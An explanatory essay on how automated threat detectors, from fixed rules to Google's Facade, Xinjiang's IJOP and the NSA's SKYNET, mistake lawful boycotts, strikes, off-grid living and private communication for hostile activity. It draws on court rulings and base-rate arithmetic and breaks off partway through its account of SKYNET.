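# When automated threat detection mistakes lawful non-cooperation for hostile activity

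## What counts as lawful non-cooperation?

Automated threat detection uses software to pick out people, messages or events that may be hostile. Police forces, intelligence agencies, employers and social media companies use it to look for terrorists, criminals, disloyal staff and abusive posts. Some of the people it flags have only refused to do something, or stopped taking part in something, as the law allows.

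People mistook lawful non-cooperation for hostile activity before software did. In 1966 several hundred black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, voted to stop shopping at white-owned stores until local leaders met a list of demands for racial equality. One supporter, Julia Johnson, later told a court, "I just stayed out of the stores." Nobody had threatened Johnson, who wanted the right to vote, a fair chance at a job, and the title "Mrs." in place of "aunt" or "girl". But a few other people had used violence against shoppers who broke the boycott, and the merchants sued. A trial judge held 130 defendants liable for more than $1.2 million. Mississippi's Supreme Court cut back parts of that judgment but agreed that the entire boycott was unlawful. Judges had heard the evidence and still put people who stayed out of the stores in the same category as people who fired shots. The US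 Supreme Court reversed them in *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Claiborne Hardware Co* (1982).

### The main forms

Lawful non-cooperation means refusing, withdrawing or opting out in a way the law allows. Whether a refusal is lawful can depend on the country or the purpose.

A boycott is a joint refusal to buy. In the Mississippi case, the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech and assembly, protects the nonviolent elements of a political boycott. These included picketing, speeches and social pressure on people who kept shopping, whose names supporters read aloud at meetings in a church. But lawmakers may stop businesses from combining to suppress competition, and they may ban some secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures a neutral company to influence the employer it has a dispute with. In each case, a sales ledger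 would show much the same loss of customers.

A strike is a joint refusal to work. In May 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, advised by ten votes to four that a core labour treaty of 1948 protects the right to strike. The judges did not define the right's exact scope, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). The opinion does not bind states, according to *The Right to Strike*, a commentary by the Brazilian think tank CEBRI. National rules still largely determine whether a particular walkout is legal.

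Silence, or refusing to answer, can be a form of lawful non-cooperation. In the United States, if the police approach someone without grounds for suspicion, that person may generally ignore them and walk away.

Opting out of technology can mean living without a smartphone, paying in cash or staying off social media. In most places this is lawful because no law forbids it. In the Swiss canton of Geneva, Article 21A of the constitution includes a "right to an offline life", as translated in *Rights in the digital age* (2025), a survey by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. Geneva's voters approved the measure in June 2023 with 94 percent in favour, according to IamExpat's *The right to be offline*. Swiss federal parliamentarians rejected a similar amendment the same year, and Swissinfo quoted one of them, Damien Cottier, who thought a new right would be "more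 symbolic than useful". The sceptics may have a point about threat detection, because a right to live offline does not by itself stop an analyst from treating a missing phone as a reason to look closer.

Private communication is also a form of refusal, since the person declines to let others watch. Examples include encrypting messages, deliberately leaving a phone at home, and wearing a mask at a march. The fullest international treatment of such conduct at protests is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly*. The Committee is a group of experts that monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. Its general comments interpret the treaty and carry weight with courts, but unlike the treaty, they do not bind states. The Committee interprets the right of peaceful assembly as covering messages between participants before and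 during a protest, including online. It also says that a mask is not in itself a sign of violent intent, since people may wear one because they fear reprisals or want privacy from new surveillance technologies. Authorities should therefore allow anonymity, it says, unless a person's conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest or there is a similarly compelling reason.

### Civil disobedience, sabotage and violence

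In a factory dispute, a worker who stays at home during a legal strike is practising lawful non-cooperation. A worker who sits in the gateway to block lorries in protest, then waits for the police, is committing civil disobedience, which is open, non-violent law-breaking for a political or moral cause. Someone who climbs in at night and wrecks a machine is committing sabotage, and someone who hits a guard is committing violence. A detector built to find attacks should flag the sabotage and the violence but not the strike. The worker in the gateway may well be fined for obstruction but has not attacked anyone.

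The UN Human Rights Committee distinguishes peaceful protest from violence, which it describes as physical force against others that is likely to cause injury, death or "serious damage to property". Pushing, shoving and blocking traffic do not qualify. Peacefulness is also separate from legality, so a march whose organisers skipped the required paperwork can still be a peaceful assembly, and non-violent civil disobedience can be protected in the same way. Sabotage is harder to classify. Wrecking a machine would probably count as serious damage, whereas putting glue in a lock probably would not, though it is still a crime. Wearing a helmet or gas mask does not by itself show that a protester is violent, and the Committee wants authorities to consider the circumstances, including any evidence of violent intent.

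Peaceful protesters are also not automatically liable for other people's violence. The trial judge in Mississippi described ten incidents, including shots fired into people's homes, and placed none of them after 1966, yet he awarded the merchants all their losses for seven years. The US Supreme Court objected that a state may make people pay for the results of violence but not for the results of peaceful protest that happened alongside it. Nor is a member of a group liable unless the group itself had unlawful goals and the member specifically intended to further them. Some of the boycott's supporters had stood outside stores and recorded names, and the justices found "nothing unlawful" in that.

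The UN Human Rights Committee takes a similar view. It presumes that an assembly is peaceful and does not attribute isolated violence to everyone present. Both the Committee and the justices allow exceptions. In the Committee's reading, participation loses its protection once violence is manifestly widespread. The justices contrasted the Mississippi case with an older dispute over milk deliveries, in which bombings, beatings and more than fifty smashed windows had justified an order that also barred peaceful picketing. A detector therefore needs evidence about a person before flagging them, unless violence has become so common that joining in is itself some evidence.

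### Refusal as evidence

For decades, American courts have considered, in cases about police officers rather than machines, whether a refusal can itself be a reason for suspicion.

In *Florida v. Bostick* (1991), two sheriff's officers boarded a bus during a stop in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, and asked to search the luggage of Terrance Bostick, a passenger they had no particular reason to suspect. They found cocaine. According to the state, Bostick had agreed to the search after hearing that he could refuse, so the dispute was over whether a passenger in the cramped aisle of a bus is free enough to say no. The US Supreme Court's majority sent the case back to the Florida courts to decide whether a reasonable passenger would have felt free to decline. In explaining this test, it repeated a rule from earlier cases that a refusal to cooperate, "without more", does not give the police the minimum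 justification they need to detain someone.

The rule and the test support each other, because nobody could freely say yes if saying no were itself a ground for detention. Three justices dissented, partly because they thought that officers who question bus passengers this way rely on an "intimidating show of authority", which would leave passengers little freedom to refuse in practice.

The words "without more" also leave open how much a refusal can count when combined with other facts. The rule limits only detention and seizure, so it does not cover raising a person's score in a database, although laws on police data and AI may apply.

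US law treats running from the police differently from staying silent or walking away. In September 1995, four police cars drove in convoy into a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. A man named Wardlow was standing beside a building with a bag in his hand. He looked at the officers and ran, and they caught him and found a loaded handgun in the bag. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the officers had enough suspicion to stop him. The majority reasoned that someone who stays put and keeps silent, or who walks on, is going about their business, and that running is the opposite. It also took the neighbourhood into account, though being there would not have been enough on its own.

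All nine justices accepted that people run for innocent reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, gave examples such as catching a bus, sheltering from a coming storm or avoiding a bore. Illinois had asked for a rule that the police may stop anyone who flees at the sight of them, and Wardlow for a rule that flight alone is never enough. The US Supreme Court adopted neither. The justices disagreed over how much one officer's brief testimony could support.

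The majority conceded that courts have no empirical studies of what suspicious behaviour indicates, and so must rely on "commonsense judgments". On the majority's account, a bad guess in a street stop does fairly little damage, because the officer investigates briefly and must let the person go if nothing turns up. This matters for software because a detector can apply the same guess to millions of people at once, with no guarantee that anyone will follow up a given flag and clear it.

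The UN Human Rights Committee says that associating someone with a peaceful assembly does not by itself give the authorities reasonable grounds to stop and search that person, and that states may not use counter-terrorism laws to criminalise merely taking part in such an assembly. The Committee accepts that surveillance technology can protect the public by detecting threats of violence, but warns that it can also scare people away from lawful protest.

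### Four kinds of detector

A threat detector is any automated system that marks people, messages or events as possibly hostile. Its operator is the agency or company that runs it and decides what it should look for. Detectors work in quite different ways. To see how, suppose the merchants of Claiborne County had wanted to use modern software to find dangerous boycotters.

The simplest kind of automated detection uses fixed rules. A person writes a condition, such as a household's spending at the listed stores falling to zero within a month, and the computer flags every household that meets it. Such a rule is crude but easy to inspect, and anyone who reads it can see that it would flag Julia Johnson.

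Anomaly detection software builds a statistical model of normal behaviour from past records and flags whatever departs from it, so nobody has to define what a threat looks like. If a family has bought its groceries at the same store every Saturday for ten years and then stops, that is a large departure, whether the family has joined a boycott or moved away. The system measures how unusual behaviour is, and a refusal usually is unusual, at least at first. If a boycott lasts and the system updates its model, it may start to flag the people who still shop there instead.

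A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, for instance as "conspirator" or "bystander". Training adjusts the model until its answers match those labels reasonably well, so the labellers' beliefs shape how it classifies new cases. The Mississippi trial judge regarded voluntary participation in the boycott as enough for liability. A classifier trained on his findings could easily treat attendance at the weekly civil rights meetings as a sign of guilt, an inference the US Supreme Court expressly rejected.

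The newest kind is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that follows a written policy. The operator describes in ordinary words what to flag, and the model classifies each message by whether it fits that description. The operator can change the categories by rewriting the policy, without collecting new examples. The system is an AI overseer if it watches people's activity or messages and can flag, restrict or report them.

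A sentence from the Mississippi trial record would be a fair test for such a model. Marjorie Brandon, who sometimes served as secretary of the local civil rights branch, testified to hearing at meetings that anyone caught trading in the boycotted stores would be "dealt with". She took this to mean that somebody would do something to them. The US Supreme Court found her testimony too weak to support a massive damages award, since it did not show who had spoken, how often, or whether anyone else at the meetings had endorsed the words. A language model that receives only the sentence has even less evidence than the justices had.

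### How to describe the errors

Recall is the share of real threats that a detector flags. A system that flags everybody has perfect recall, so recall means little on its own. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless people whom the system flags. It is easily mistaken for the chance that a given flag is wrong. An officer assessing a flagged person needs to know the system's precision, the share of flagged people who are dangerous. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of real threats in the whole population examined. Where that share is tiny, a detector with a low false positive rate can still flag mostly innocent people.

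Every one of these figures depends on somebody having decided which cases were real threats.

### Three ways to flag the wrong person

When a detector flags someone like Julia Johnson, the fault can lie in any of three places, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

Sometimes the model misclassifies a post. For example, a customer writes that a boycott is going to kill a supermarket chain, and the software marks the post as a death threat. The operator wanted to detect threats of violence, but the software flagged a figure of speech. Better training or more context can reduce errors like this.

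In other cases the software has the facts right, but the proxy does not measure hostility. A proxy is a measurable feature, such as a switched-off phone, that stands in for the thing that matters, such as hostile intent. The phone was off, or the family did stop shopping, or the man did run, and a better sensor would only confirm this. The inference from the feature to the intent needs evidence, and for flight from the police the majority in *Illinois v. Wardlow* had to rely on common sense to make it.

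The last possibility is that the operator counts dissent as hostile activity. A detector built to the Mississippi trial judge's theory of liability would have flagged Johnson, who testified to supporting the boycott freely, and the flag would have been correct under that theory. The judge objected to staying out of the stores itself, so the detector would not have been relying on a proxy. Engineers cannot fix this by improving the model, since it already flags what the operator wanted flagged.

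Two checks usually separate these failures. The first is whether the software's conclusion about the words or the event was true. If it was false, the model made an error. If it was true, the second check is whether the operator would drop the flag on learning that the person meant no harm. If so, the flag was a bad proxy for harmful intent; otherwise, the operator wanted dissenters flagged.

Real systems can blur the line between lawful non-cooperation and hostile activity, especially when a classifier's training labels reflect someone's hostility to protest and the operator has never noticed. Accuracy figures may not reveal this bias. If the trial judge's findings had been used as the correct labels, a detector that flagged every willing boycotter in Claiborne County could have scored close to perfect on both precision and recall.

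## Why do accurate detectors still flag mostly innocent people?

When real threats are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the operator wants to catch only attackers and everyone agrees on who counts as an attacker.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Call the base rate b, the detector's recall s and its false positive rate f. Correct flags then amount to sb of the population, and false flags to f(1 − b). Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision:

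precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence.

If 100 people in a population of one million are attackers, a detector with a recall of 90 percent would flag 90 of them. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless people. About 0.9 percent of the 10,089 people flagged would be attackers.

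Even catching all 100 attackers would raise precision to only about 1 percent, whereas cutting the false positive rate by 90 percent would raise it to about 8 percent. For a flag to be right more often than wrong, the detector could flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless people. A flag does raise the probability that a person is an attacker from one in 10,000 to about one in 112. That may justify looking at the person more closely, but it is weak grounds for taking any action against them.

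Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a site with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If the software caught every trace but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. For two thirds to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000. Axelsson had to assume the number of break-ins because real figures were hard to get.

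In the technical sense, a detector's accuracy is the share of people it classifies correctly. The detector in the example above scores 99 percent, but software that flagged nobody would score 99.99 percent. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure because correct decisions about harmless traffic dominate the score. Erbacher also found researchers using "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. The detector in the example has a false alarm rate of 1 percent under one of these definitions and 99 percent under another.

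### What an average can hide

So far the example has treated all harmless people alike. Suppose instead that 5,000 of them are dissenters, who boycott, strike or leave their phones at home, and that the detector flags 20 percent of these dissenters while its overall false positive rate stays at 1 percent.

| Group | People | Share flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 90% | 90 |
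| Dissenters | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 994,900 | about 0.9% | 8,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1% | 10,089 |

Dissenters are 0.5 percent of the population but account for about a tenth of the false flags. They are about 22 times as likely to be flagged as other harmless people, yet the detector's recall, precision and overall false positive rate are unchanged. The detector could even flag all 5,000 dissenters and still have an overall false positive rate of 1 percent, as long as it flagged only about 0.5 percent of everyone else. To detect this disparity, an operator has to measure the false positive rate for dissenters separately.

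### Rare is not the same as hostile

One reason a detector might flag dissenters more often than other people is that an anomaly detector estimates only how common a behaviour is overall. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who behaves in a certain way is a threat also depends on how common threats are and how common the behaviour is among them. Rare behaviour is evidence of a threat only if it is more common among threats than among other people, and a detector trained on normal behaviour has no information about that. For example, very few commuters ride a unicycle, but there is no reason to think that attackers ride them more than other people do.

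People who run these systems know that most anomalies are harmless. Graham, Kukla and colleagues (2021) say this of anomaly-based tools in general in *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product*, a study of a commercial product that monitors employees' computers.

Fixed rules have the same problem. The same study examined alerts from one of the product's customers, an organisation with more than 15,000 users. Rules that the customer's analysts had helped to write produced nearly 900,000 alerts in 27 months. A single dummy account set off over 100,000 of them, and early on, the software raised alerts because people were watching long videos. Even after the researchers removed the worst of these faults, more than 13,500 users, or about nine in ten, had set off at least one alert. The researchers did not count how many of those alerts were mistaken, but it is hard to believe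 that so many users were a threat to the organisation.

### Google's Facade

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google, describes in unusual detail an anomaly detector that has looked for insider threats at the company since 2018. The paper defines these as employees who abuse their authorised access, have been tricked by an outsider, or have had their accounts taken over by one.

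Whenever an employee opens a document, queries a data table or visits an internal site, Facade compares a description of the resource with a description of the employee. The resource's description lists the people who have used it, weighted by how often, and doesn't draw on the resource's contents. The employee's description includes job type and length of service, but it is mainly a list of the colleagues they meet, whose code they review, or who share their manager or budget.

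Neural networks turn each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two embeddings, which is small when the arrows point in nearly the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. A chip designer who opens a chip design should get a low score.

Google has few records of real insider attacks, and it expects the next attack to differ from the last. So its engineers train Facade on a year of ordinary logs, which they assume to be almost entirely innocent, and create artificial anomalies by shuffling who did what. If Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a chip design, they add false records in which Alice opened the chip design and Bob opened the budget. Training lowers the scores of real records and raises those of shuffled ones.

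Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, this procedure ranks events by a ratio called lift:

lift = P(a, c) / (P(a) × P(c))

Here P(a, c) is how often action a and personal context c occur together, and P(a) × P(c) is how often they would occur together by chance. The lower the lift, the higher the anomaly score. A person is therefore suspicious only when the combination is unexpected, not merely for having an unusual job or opening a file that few people read. This improves on counting rare events, but the formula still has no term for harm.

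One of the team's experiments illustrates the gap. The researchers copied records of simulated attacks into the training data as if they were normal work. Facade could still find some of the attacks when the data held up to 16 copies of each. At 256 copies it did worse than random guessing because the attacks, though just as hostile, were no longer unusual in the data.

The team designed Facade around a budget of ten audits a day, where each audit is an analyst's review of one person. Most detectors produce too many false alerts for that budget. At 10 million events a day, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would produce 10,000 of them.

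To test Facade, fifteen employees spent two weeks playing attackers, with goals such as finding the plans for an unreleased device. They left about 1,000 traces among the company's normal activity. Analysts working down Facade's list from the most suspicious event would reach the first of these traces after checking less than 0.0003 percent of events. Facade's lowest reported false positive rate comes from that trace, which was the easiest to find. Google's logs hold about 10 billion events a year after engineers remove repetition, so even 0.0003 percent is about 80 events a day.

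Google therefore ranks people as well as events. Facade groups each person's actions over seven days into clusters of similar behaviour, then adds up the highest score from each cluster. If analysts had audited ten people a day and recognised every attacker they audited, they would have found three or four of the fifteen attackers. The other reported rate, below 0.01 percent, comes from auditing ten people a day out of more than 100,000.

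These results are good for the field, but the 0.01 percent is a daily rate. Ten audits a day is 3,650 a year, and if real insider attacks are rare, almost all of those audits will be of innocent people. The two-week exercise would have produced 140 audits, of which roughly one in forty would have reached a simulated attacker. Keeping false alarms so low also meant that Facade missed at least eleven of the fifteen attackers. Its designers acknowledge that it is unsuited to catching people who steal files they need for their own work.

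Google checks whether certain categories of employee are over-represented in the results. This is the right kind of check for finding disparities that an average hides. But it could protect dissenters only if the company knew who they were, and a company list of dissenters would itself be dangerous.

### The trouble with the test data

There was no suitable public data for comparing Facade with rival systems. Many researchers use Carnegie Mellon University's CERT data set, which simulates the computer activity of an imaginary workforce. Its harmless activity was generated by random sampling from assumed probabilities. Kantchelian and colleagues object that real employees are much more varied and unpredictable, so a detector tested on CERT may appear to make fewer mistakes than it would in a large company. Such a simulation is likely to leave out harmless eccentrics, who matter most here.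 However, Facade's own figures come from Google's logs, which are secret, so outsiders cannot check them.

CERT-based tests can also contain far too many attackers. *AnyThreat* (Haidar, Gaber and Kovalchuk, 2018) tested a detector on three groups of simulated employees, including a group of 80 IT administrators, 12 of them malicious. The detector caught about 87.5 percent of the threats, with a false positive rate of 3.36 percent at best. These rates are for four-hour blocks of activity, but if they applied to whole people, precision among those 80 administrators would be about 82 percent. In a workforce with one attacker in 10,000, it would be about 0.3 percent.

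### Refusing alone and refusing together

Facade also discards odd events that similar colleagues produced, before analysts see them. This step matters a good deal to people who refuse to cooperate. If two people with similar coworkers open similar resources at around the same time, there is probably a business reason. The designers also argue that an attacker would find it much harder to compromise several employees than one. In the version they tested, one similar colleague was enough to clear an event. At the strictest settings, the step cut false positives for visits to internal sites more than twentyfold.

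Social media companies have mostly worked from the opposite assumption, because their opponents were organised campaigns. In 2018 Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) traces how such definitions widened. By 2021 Facebook also had a category for networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break its rules and cause harm. Twitter had one for "groups, movements, or campaigns" whose coordinated activity results in harm. Both categories still require harm, so a boycott does not automatically fall within them. But harm is difficult to compute, and the detection tools measure how similarly accounts behave.

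A typical tool links accounts that behave alike, drops the weak links and looks for clusters in what remains. Boycotts and protests will produce clusters too. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) gives fandoms and grassroots initiatives as examples of harmless, authentic coordination.

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested how well patterns of coordination distinguish state-backed campaigns from legitimate communities on Twitter. Their classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98 on new activity from campaigns already in the training data. It fell to 0.71 on campaigns and communities the classifier had not been trained on, mainly because of more false positives. The legitimate communities were members of the US Congress,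 members of the UK Parliament, academics and a random set of accounts. They did not include a boycott or protest movement, which would have been a harder test. Legitimate communities also outnumbered campaigns by at most nine to one, so precision would probably be lower on a real platform.

These designs burden different people because whether acting with others makes someone look more or less suspicious depends on the kind of attacker the designers had in mind. An engineer at a large company might read the files of a military contract in another department before deciding whether to refuse to work on it. If nobody similar has opened those files, Facade's filter doesn't help the engineer. If a teammate reads them the same afternoon, the filter may discard both events. Online, a coordination detector is unlikely to flag a lone customer announcing a personal boycott, but 5,000 customers posting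 the same slogan in one evening form the kind of cluster it is designed to find. These outcomes are inferences from how the systems work, since neither Kantchelian and colleagues nor Vargas and colleagues tested them on people who were refusing something.

Refusing to do something leaves no access record for Facade to score, but it could still affect an employee's score indirectly. Facade ignores meetings that employees mark as private, and it gets no data from meetings they do not attend. An employee who keeps to themselves therefore has fewer recorded links to colleagues, which might make their ordinary work look less expected.

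### Can a human check solve the problem?

Even so, a hundred wrong flags may be acceptable for finding one attacker if each flag only prompts someone to take a quick look and isn't treated as a verdict. Narrowing a search from one person in 10,000 to one in 112 saves a great deal of work.

Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger records to national authorities, whose computers compare them with databases and preset criteria. According to *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, individual review found that at least five out of six people the system identified in 2018 and 2019 were incorrect matches. The court held that this did not make the system inappropriate, since it had also identified passengers who posed a risk. But it added that the system's appropriateness "essentially depends" on the proper working of the human review that follows.

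In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula criticise the judges for not addressing the base-rate problem, although it was raised at the hearing. The judges did not specify how many false positives would be too many. Thönnes and Vavoula also doubt that officials facing thousands of false matches can examine each one meaningfully.

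How well the reply works depends partly on the number of flags. At Erbacher's figure of 12 alerts an hour per analyst, one person could review the 10,089 flags in the worked example in about 21 working weeks, which is manageable for a single screening of a million people. Continuous monitoring can produce far more flags. Erbacher applied a false positive rate of 0.37%, close to the best in the literature, to one organisation's network traffic from 2011 and got about 443,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy some 37,000 analysts on every shift.

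Reviewers also have to keep judging each alarm for themselves. Axelsson expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them. Thönnes and Vavoula worry about the opposite habit, automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on what a computer recommends. Erbacher writes that the usual reassurance that analysts can quickly skip the obvious mistakes is "never validated".

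Even a conscientious reviewer needs a fact that the detector did not have to tell whether a flag is wrong. If a passenger shares a name with a suspect, a date of birth may quickly show whether they are the same person, but no such record shows why someone switched off their phone at a protest. Reviewing a flag is harder still when the score comes without an explanation. At the organisation in Graham and colleagues' study, the head of the security team valued alerts from written rules over those from the AI component because it was hard to tell why the AI had flagged something.

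Review acts as a second detector, with its own error rates. If a very good reviewer keeps 95 percent of the attackers in the worked example under suspicion and clears 99 percent of the innocent people, about 86 attackers and 100 innocent people remain. If the reviewer distrusts protesters and clears only 90 percent of the dissenters, 100 dissenters remain under suspicion, along with about 90 other innocent people. Dissenters make up one in 200 of the population but would then be more than half of the innocent people left. Thönnes and Vavoula cite studies of this tendency, called selective adherence, in which people follow a computer's advice more readily when it fits what they already believe.

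Human review can protect wrongly flagged people if reviewers have the time and information to clear them and nothing happens to them in the meantime. Matching names against a list can meet those conditions, but judging why someone refused to cooperate usually cannot, because no record that a reviewer could quickly check would settle the question, and a longer check means investigating a person for something lawful. Even a check that takes the operator little effort can interfere with the person's rights, since the CJEU treats passing personal data to a public authority as an interference whether or not it causes any inconvenience.

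Some operators may prefer to wait before acting on a flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between responding to every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. Waiting for repeated flags should reduce accidental errors, since a chance mistake is unlikely to recur. It helps a person who lives without a smartphone much less, because the detector will flag them again the next day for the same reason.

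## Why have off-grid living and private communication been flagged?

In Xinjiang, in north-west China, police have used a system that detects when it can no longer track a phone and assigns an official to find out why. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) gathers data on everyone who lives in the region, including about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published by Human Rights Watch in May 2019, gave outsiders a good deal of information about the system, which researchers obtained by reverse-engineering the app that connects officials to it.

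### The Xinjiang platform

The app was free for anyone to download when the researchers found it. In the interview *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019), Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch explains how they confirmed its origin. Every app carries a digital certificate that identifies its developer, and this one's matched the certificate on another app that the same company had released through a Chinese government website. At the time, the company belonged to the state-owned military contractor that built the IJOP. Cure53, a security firm in Berlin, then helped the researchers read the code and recreate many of the app's screens.

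They had no password and did not connect to the IJOP's servers, so they could see which questions the app showed officials and which alerts it could display, but not how the central system worked or how many alerts it sent. Much of the system appeared to run on simple fixed rules, such as an instruction to investigate whenever a car's driver is not its registered owner.

The app contains a list of 36 "person types" that the authorities wanted officials to watch for, such as people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without the state's permission. Officials assigned the type themselves, choosing it from a drop-down menu while collecting information from someone, for instance on the street or in a political education camp. The app also lists 51 suspicious network tools. Officials asked whether a person used any of them and entered the account name. Most were foreign messaging services such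 as WhatsApp, Telegram and Viber, and others were virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a person's internet traffic and can get round government blocks.

Other information did come from machines. The table separates the two as far as Human Rights Watch could.

| What drew attention | Where the information came from |
|---|---|
| A phone, ID card or vehicle that had gone "off-grid" | Location records in the central system |
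| Unusual electricity use | Household meter readings |
| Driving someone else's car | Number-plate readers and ID checks at petrol stations |
| Passing a checkpoint while on a list | ID cards, facial recognition, and "data doors" that secretly read phone identifiers |
| WhatsApp, a VPN or unusual software | Officials who searched phones, and some alerts whose source is unclear |
| Avoiding neighbours and the front door | Probably officials on home visits |
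| Religion, politics, height and blood type | Officials' questions |

The authorities regarded "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door" as suspicious. According to Wang, the government sent officials to stay in Muslim families' homes and report anything unusual. If that is how the authorities learned who avoided the front door, the information came from people rather than sensors, although the IJOP also had access to cameras.

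The app's closest equivalent to a "no smartphone" alert is its off-grid alert for phones, which the American digital rights group EFF takes to include people who have simply stopped using one. An official who received the alert had to find out why the phone had disappeared, choose a reason from a menu, and record whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. For ID cards, the menu included being in hospital, being at school, "criminal detention" and "political education", so the designers evidently expected the system to lose track of people the state had locked up.

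An electricity alert gave the official the dates and the meter reading. The official could then record that the household had bought new appliances, was renovating or ran a farm. The official could also mark the person as suspicious because there was "no explanation", so failing to account for its electricity use counted against the household.

At some checkpoints the alert came with an instruction, which the code suggests was to collect information from the person, hold them for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. Alim, as Human Rights Watch calls him, moved around freely for a week after his release from a police detention centre. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to a station. An officer told him that the list changed daily and that he should stay out of public places.

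In other cases officials did the detecting themselves. Inzhu, a woman who lives abroad, said they searched her husband's phone during a visit to Xinjiang and found WhatsApp. He explained that phones in the country where he lived came with it installed. They asked for a receipt, which Inzhu sent, but soon afterwards they took him to a political education camp. The electricity alert looks like a crude proxy for something else, since its menu allowed for innocent reasons, but Inzhu's husband was sent to a camp even after giving an innocent reason with paperwork. Studying the software alone cannot settle whether the authorities wanted lawful conduct flagged. But many of the triggers, including WhatsApp and long stays abroad, were not crimes under Chinese law, and Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system.

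The Chinese government has defended its surveillance in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism and said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Xinjiang has had real attacks, including the bombing of a market in Urumqi in 2014. But the government hasn't published the data needed to work out how many of the IJOP's alerts led to an attacker, and that number would mean little anyway because its legal definition of terrorism is so broad.

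The platform had far more reviewers than Google's Facade, which had to fit its alerts into ten audits a day. Xinjiang's government had sent out 200,000 officials to visit households, so it could investigate very weak signals. The app scored these officials' performance, and the authorities detained officials they thought disloyal as part of the same campaign, so an official who was in doubt about someone had good reason to recommend further investigation.

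### Electricity and water bills

Democracies have also used household meters to look for wrongdoing, though for narrower purposes and with courts able to intervene. For more than a decade, Sacramento's public electricity utility in California searched its customers' records to help the police find indoor cannabis farms, whose lamps use a lot of power. The utility used smart meter readings to pick out heavy users across entire postal districts, and the police decided whom to investigate. Lawyers for the residents who sued counted more than 33,000 tips to the police.

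In November 2025 the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled that the programme broke a state law on the privacy of electricity data. That law lets a utility disclose records for an ongoing investigation. The court held that regularly requesting records on everybody in a district, in the hope of finding signs of a crime, is not an ongoing investigation. It based its ruling on the lack of prior suspicion, so more accurate tips would not have changed the outcome.

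In the Netherlands, very low water use can bring a benefit claimant under suspicion. Dutch benefits depend partly on where and with whom a person lives, and a home that uses almost no water may be empty because a claimant who reports living alone is really living with a partner elsewhere. The Central Appeals Tribunal, the country's highest court for social security, has held in a series of judgments that extremely low consumption, around seven cubic metres a year or less, justifies a presumption that the claimant does not live at the address. The claimant must then show that it is plausible that they do.

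Very low water use is a better proxy than most in this section. Nearly everyone drinks, washes and flushes a toilet at home, so it is fairly strong evidence that nobody lives there, and the authority is using it to judge residence rather than hostility. The rule fails for the few people who live at the address but collect rainwater, wash at a gym or are extremely frugal. Like the household in Xinjiang with no explanation for its electricity use, they have to prove how they live at home, which other people rarely see. The Dutch claimant, however, can argue the case before a judge.

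### Phones that behave like a courier's

In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to identify al-Qaeda's couriers from how they used their phones. The whistleblower Edward Snowden leaked the NSA slides describing the method, *SKYNET* (2012), and The Intercept published them in May 2015. Analysts had a handful of phones that they believed belonged to couriers and wanted to find others that "behave similarly". They scanned about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. One person can have several selectors, though the figure is often described as 55 million people.

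The analysts calculated 80 features for each selector from records of calls and locations, without needing to know what anybody said. These included how many calls it received a day and how many different mobile phone cells it appeared in. A second set of slides, which The Intercept quotes, mentions "excessive SIM or handset swapping", "incoming calls only", overnight trips and visits to airports. A courier who wants to avoid being tracked might well do these things, but so might someone who shares a handset with relatives, has no credit for outgoing calls, or doesn't like being tracked. The slides do not show how much weight any one of these habits carried.

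A random forest, a large set of decision trees, gave the best results. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features, such as whether a phone appeared in more than a certain number of cells. The trees are trained on different random samples of the data, and the forest combines their outputs into a score.

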